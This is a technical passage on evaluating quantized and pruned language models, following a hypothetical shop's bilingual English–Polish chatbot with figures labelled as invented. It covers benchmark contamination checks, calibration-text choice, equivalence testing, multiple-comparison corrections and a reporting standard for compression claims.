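Calibration studies separate data in similar ways. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) compared calibration languages in *Calibrating Beyond English*, reserving 5,000 Wikipedia articles for evaluation and excluding them from the calibration text. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on a benchmark that they also used for testing, they calibrated only on its training questions. These splits prevent the same item from appearing in both sets, but closely related items still can.

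### Looking for related items

The shop starts with 5,400 candidate questions and tasks for the final test and compares them with its calibration and selection data.

| Reason for removal | Items removed (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 212 |
| Shared run of eight words | 340 |
| Translation or close paraphrase | 95 |
| Wrong or ambiguous expected answer | 153 |
| **Left for the final test** | **4,600** |

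The search for shared runs of words first flagged 2,900 items, because most chats contain the shop's standard greeting. The shop removed such standard text and searched again. Developers who check training data for benchmark questions face the same problem. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's models, describes a check that first strips recurring templates, then looks for matching text and similar meaning. The check found training samples related to 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

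Text matching alone misses reworded items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared eight-unit sequences across 208 benchmarks and says this search cannot find paraphrases or translations. Translations matter especially for a bilingual test. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training collection in 36 languages, says simple text checks can miss translated benchmark questions, which can still inflate scores. The shop therefore translates its Polish chats into English, compares all the texts by meaning, and has staff read the closest pairs.

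Even this may leave many related items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched an open model's training data for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. No standard method removed more than 6.5% of these. They also trained the model on half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the trained and the unseen half but stayed flat on a related benchmark, although the model scored near chance there. Two sets of questions from the same benchmark can therefore be too similar for a strict test, even if they share no questions.

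Calibration influences a model much less than training does. When Paglieri and colleagues quantized models using the test questions and answers as calibration data, scores did not improve significantly. For a quantized model, choosing between versions by their test scores is probably a bigger risk than having a few test questions in the calibration text. Heavily pruned models depend more on their calibration text, so overlap with the test matters more for them.

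Repeated questions also make a test look larger than it is. The main suite in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* has 67 tasks but only 54 distinct inputs, so the study reran its main comparisons without the duplicates. The shop bases each tool task on a different customer's request.

Staff check the expected answers before testing either model. In the same Polish study, answers were marked wrong under an early answer key if the model had rounded an intermediate result. With that key, performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits, but after the key was corrected, the collapse came between 3 and 2 bits.

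### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The shop makes 20 compressed versions with AWQ, using five random draws from each of four calibration texts. It needs several draws because, in Singh's experiment, a new draw from the same source changed which of two methods scored higher.

| Check | Invented time per version | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 short tasks | 2 minutes | Inspect the file if it passes fewer than 27 |
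| Perplexity on chats in both languages | 5 minutes | Drop the version if perplexity is over 1.5 times the original's |
| Selection data, 1,600 items | 45 minutes | Drop a calibration text if its average loss is over 1 point beyond any limit |
| Final data | 12 hours | Reject a language if the version breaks any of its limits |
| Two weeks of live chats, with replies hidden from customers | 2 weeks | Pause the launch if staff find a serious new fault |

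One version passes only 11 of the 30 short tasks. The shop rebuilds it from the same calibration text, and the rebuilt version passes all 30, so the first file was faulty.

Patodiya proposes a similar sequence for sites that publish compressed models, starting with perplexity and a screen of 15 programming tasks. Such a screen must use tasks that working versions reliably solve. If Patodiya had picked the 15 at random from the full set of 164, the screen would have had a 94% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 23 working files. The shop uses tasks that the original model passed in all ten runs.

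Patodiya's longer test can stop as soon as a file solves 17 of the 164 tasks, because its final score can then no longer be below 10%. The shop cannot stop its final test early just because the results look good. The gap between two models can grow or shrink as more answers come in, so the shop would approve too many bad versions if it stopped whenever the gap looked favourable.

It is also easy to measure how often the original model makes faulty tool calls. In Jang and colleagues' tests, compression mostly amplified existing errors, and a Qwen model that rarely called non-existent tools showed no significant change. A high rate is only a warning that compression may add errors, since one of their Gemma models called non-existent tools 19% of the time before quantization and not significantly more often afterwards. The shop's original model makes faulty calls 0.8% of the time in English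 and 6% in Polish, so Polish tool tasks need particular attention.

The computing takes a little over 40 hours on one server, including the original model's run on the final data. Running the final test on all 20 versions would take 240 hours. Collecting and checking the questions takes longer than the computing, at three weeks of staff time.

### A grid of calibration texts and tests

The next table shows the loss in accuracy on the selection data, in percentage points. Each figure is an invented average over five draws.

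| Calibration text | English questions | Polish questions | English tool tasks | Polish tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web text | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| English support chats | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Polish support chats | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Mixture of all three | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

A cell is matched if the calibration text and the test are of the same kind. For questions, the matched losses are 0.2 points (English chats, English questions) and 0.7 points (Polish chats, Polish questions), which average 0.45. The unmatched losses are 2.6 and 1.1 points, which average 1.85, or 1.4 points more than the matched average.

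Using both languages makes the comparison fairer. Polish questions may be harder for any compressed model, and one calibration text may be better overall, but each language and each text appears once on each side of the comparison. If the difference were near zero, a good result on familiar text would be a reasonable guide to results on unfamiliar text. Here, someone who calibrated on English chats and tested only English questions would see a loss of 0.2 points and miss the 2.6 points lost in Polish. But with 400 questions per column, the difference of 1.4 points is only a rough estimate.

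The same calculation works on published results. Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA to 40% sparsity after calibrating on maths (GSM8K) or code (MBPP). With SparseGPT, average retention was 89.4% in the matched cells and 71.8% in the unmatched cells, a difference of 17.6 points, while with Wanda the difference was only 3.8 points.

For quantized models, calibrating in the test language seems to help perplexity more clearly than accuracy. Chimoto and colleagues calibrated an 8-billion-parameter Llama on several languages, and under AWQ each language's perplexity usually fell most with calibration text in that language. Under GPTQ, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU was 48.9% after English calibration, 44.3% after Swahili and 50.5% after a mixture of many languages, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. Swahili's deficit relative to English is probably not chance, though the mixture's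 advantage may be. Some of their calibration sets were translations of the same English text, which separates the effect of language from that of topic, whereas the shop's English and Polish chats differ in both.

The shop drops the two English texts because their losses on Polish tool tasks are well over the limit. It chooses the mixture, whose five versions lost 1.4, 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 and 5.2 points on those tasks, and sends the best version to the final test. A loss measured on 400 tasks has a standard error of nearly two points, so that version's low loss may be due to chance. The five-version average of 3.1 points is a better forecast, and it is slightly over the limit. A version whose true loss equals the limit passes the final test only 5% of the time.

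### The final test and the decision

The invented results below compare the chosen version with the original. The highest plausible loss is the upper end of a 90% confidence interval, and it must be below the limit.

| Capability | Items | Broken | Healed | Loss (points) | Highest plausible loss | Limit | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 1,500 | 50 | 46 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | Yes |
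| Polish questions | 1,500 | 68 | 60 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | Yes |
| English tool tasks | 800 | 44 | 40 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 | Yes |
| Polish tool tasks | 800 | 78 | 38 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 3 | No |
| All four together | 4,600 | 240 | 184 | 1.2 | 1.95 | None | – |

If the shop's only limit had been a 2-point drop in the average score, it would have approved a model that fails an additional one in twenty of its Polish tool tasks. The version that lost 1.4 points on the selection data lost 5.0 points on new tasks.

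The model also gave no unsafe replies when tested in each language on 300 requests it should refuse, so it meets that limit. After the two weeks of hidden replies, the shop uses the 4-bit model for English chats and keeps the original for Polish. The 4-bit model passed on Polish questions, but the shop cannot tell when a chat begins whether the customer will need a tool.

Staff read the 78 broken Polish tasks and find that 52 involve names or addresses. Polish place names change form with grammar. "In Łódź" is "w Łodzi", so the model must turn "Łodzi" back into "Łódź" before the address tool will accept it. The shop could add such chats to the calibration text, but it would need new final data to test the result, because the June chats would have influenced how it compresses the model.

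### The risk of false alarms

The FDA, the US drug regulator, explains that requiring a treatment to succeed on several measures makes a false conclusion of benefit less likely than relying on any one of them, but can make a real benefit easier to miss. Similarly, adding limits does not make the shop more likely to approve a bad model. A version that truly breaks one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that limit's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests.

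Extra limits make the shop more likely to reject a good model. If an undamaged version has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 41% chance of passing all four. Raising the chance of passing all four to 80% takes about 1.7 times as many questions in each test.

Testing many versions on the final data creates the opposite risk. If ten versions are each exactly at a limit and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, so the shop tests only one version.

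False alarms also become more likely when an evaluator runs many tests for loss. The FDA compares this to rain. If the chance of rain is 10% today and 10% tomorrow, the chance of rain on at least one day is close to 20%. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of quantized coding agents, corrects for this with Holm's method. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. The p-value for the shop's Polish tool tasks is below 0.001, so the loss on those tasks remains significant.

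### When there are too few items

The shop finds only 25 real Polish requests that the model should refuse. Even if the model handled all of them safely, its true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Staff therefore write more examples to reach 300, because no failures in 300 would rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. That result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and thieves may try approaches the staff didn't think of. Even a model that fails 0.2% of the time, well below the 1% limit, would make at least one mistake in 45% of such tests.

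Running the same few tasks repeatedly helps less than adding new ones. Jang and colleagues treated their four runs of each task as a group because the runs share the task's difficulty. They showed equivalence within 7.5 points in seven of ten comparisons, but that margin is much wider than the shop could accept. A test with very few items cannot detect a change. One part of the Polish study initially had three items per level, and even if all three had changed in the same direction, the p-value would have been 0.25.

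NIST, the US standards agency, reports that statistical models that account for differences between questions often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. These models make better use of the available results, but they cannot make up for kinds of request that the test leaves out. If an evaluator still has too few questions, Singh recommends either widening the margin and disclosing the change, or reporting the difference and its interval without claiming equivalence.

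### What published claims report

Published claims rarely include enough information for readers to repeat such a check. Singh collected 17 claims from research papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was as good as its original, or negligibly worse. One was excluded because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source.

None of the remaining 16 declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the numbers given by the other six were all measured results. None released item-by-item results for the tasks concerned, though three did so for other tasks.

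Singh could assess the evaluations behind 11 of the claims, and ten had enough questions for an equivalence test at a 2-point margin. The exception, from the GPTQ paper, had 1,838 questions and needed an estimated 2,010. Four of the other five claims left out necessary information, such as the number of questions or the baseline. The fifth, from the AWQ paper, concerned a graded score for image captions, which Singh's method does not cover.

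These counts depend on a flip rate that Singh estimated for each claim from other compressed models, because none of the sources reported one. With a slightly lower estimate, the GPTQ paper's evaluation would have been large enough. Singh's formula also understates the number of questions needed, so a corrected one might show that some of the ten were too small. An earlier version of the audit found four evaluations too small because it treated each source's measured difference as its margin, which Singh later withdrew as a mistake. The 16 claims are also not a representative sample of the field.

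Establishing equivalence requires running an equivalence test, even when the evaluation has enough questions. For most of these claims, only the researchers who made them can run the test, and they already have the results they need.

### A five-line reporting standard

Singh proposes that every claim about a compressed model include five things. The table applies them to the shop's English version, with invented entries.

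| Singh's standard | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | 2 points for questions and 3 for tool tasks, set before compression |
| Run the paired test at that margin | Highest plausible losses of 1.3 and 2.4 points |
| Report flips beside the net change | 6.4% flipped for a net loss of 0.3 points; 10.5% for 0.5 points |
| Give the number of items used and the number required | 1,500 used and 990 required; 800 used and 722 required |
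| Release item-by-item results | Right or wrong for both models on every item |

Most of this takes little extra work, because a paired evaluation already produces the numbers. The standard can also expose a weak test. Singh applies it to a comparison of GPTQ and AWQ that used 1,000 questions but needed 2,730, so the report has to state that the test was too small.

A badly damaged model could still satisfy all five lines. For example, a report on English MMLU alone could meet the standard while omitting the losses in other languages that von Rad and colleagues found with 4-bit GPTQ. The five lines also leave out calibration, perhaps because Singh intended them for any two similar models, but Singh's own experiment shows that calibration can change the result.

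For compressed models, a report should therefore add:

- **Calibration:** the source of the text, its languages, the number of samples and the number of random draws. The shop would report a mixture of web text and support chats in two languages, with five draws.
- **Selection:** how many versions the developers compared, and on what data. The shop compared 20 and tested one on the final data.
- **Coverage:** results and limits for each capability, including those that failed or that nobody tested. The shop would report the Polish failure and state that it did not test very long chats.
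- **Conditions:** the exact file, prompt, chat template, scoring rules and serving software.

These additions still leave much to the evaluator's judgement, and there is little official guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

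The fifth line can also conflict with keeping a test held out, because published questions can end up in later training or calibration data. The shop's questions also come from private chats, so it could instead publish each item's number, language and task type, along with both models' results. Outsiders could then recompute the flips and the intervals, but only someone with access to the chats could check whether the expected answers were right.
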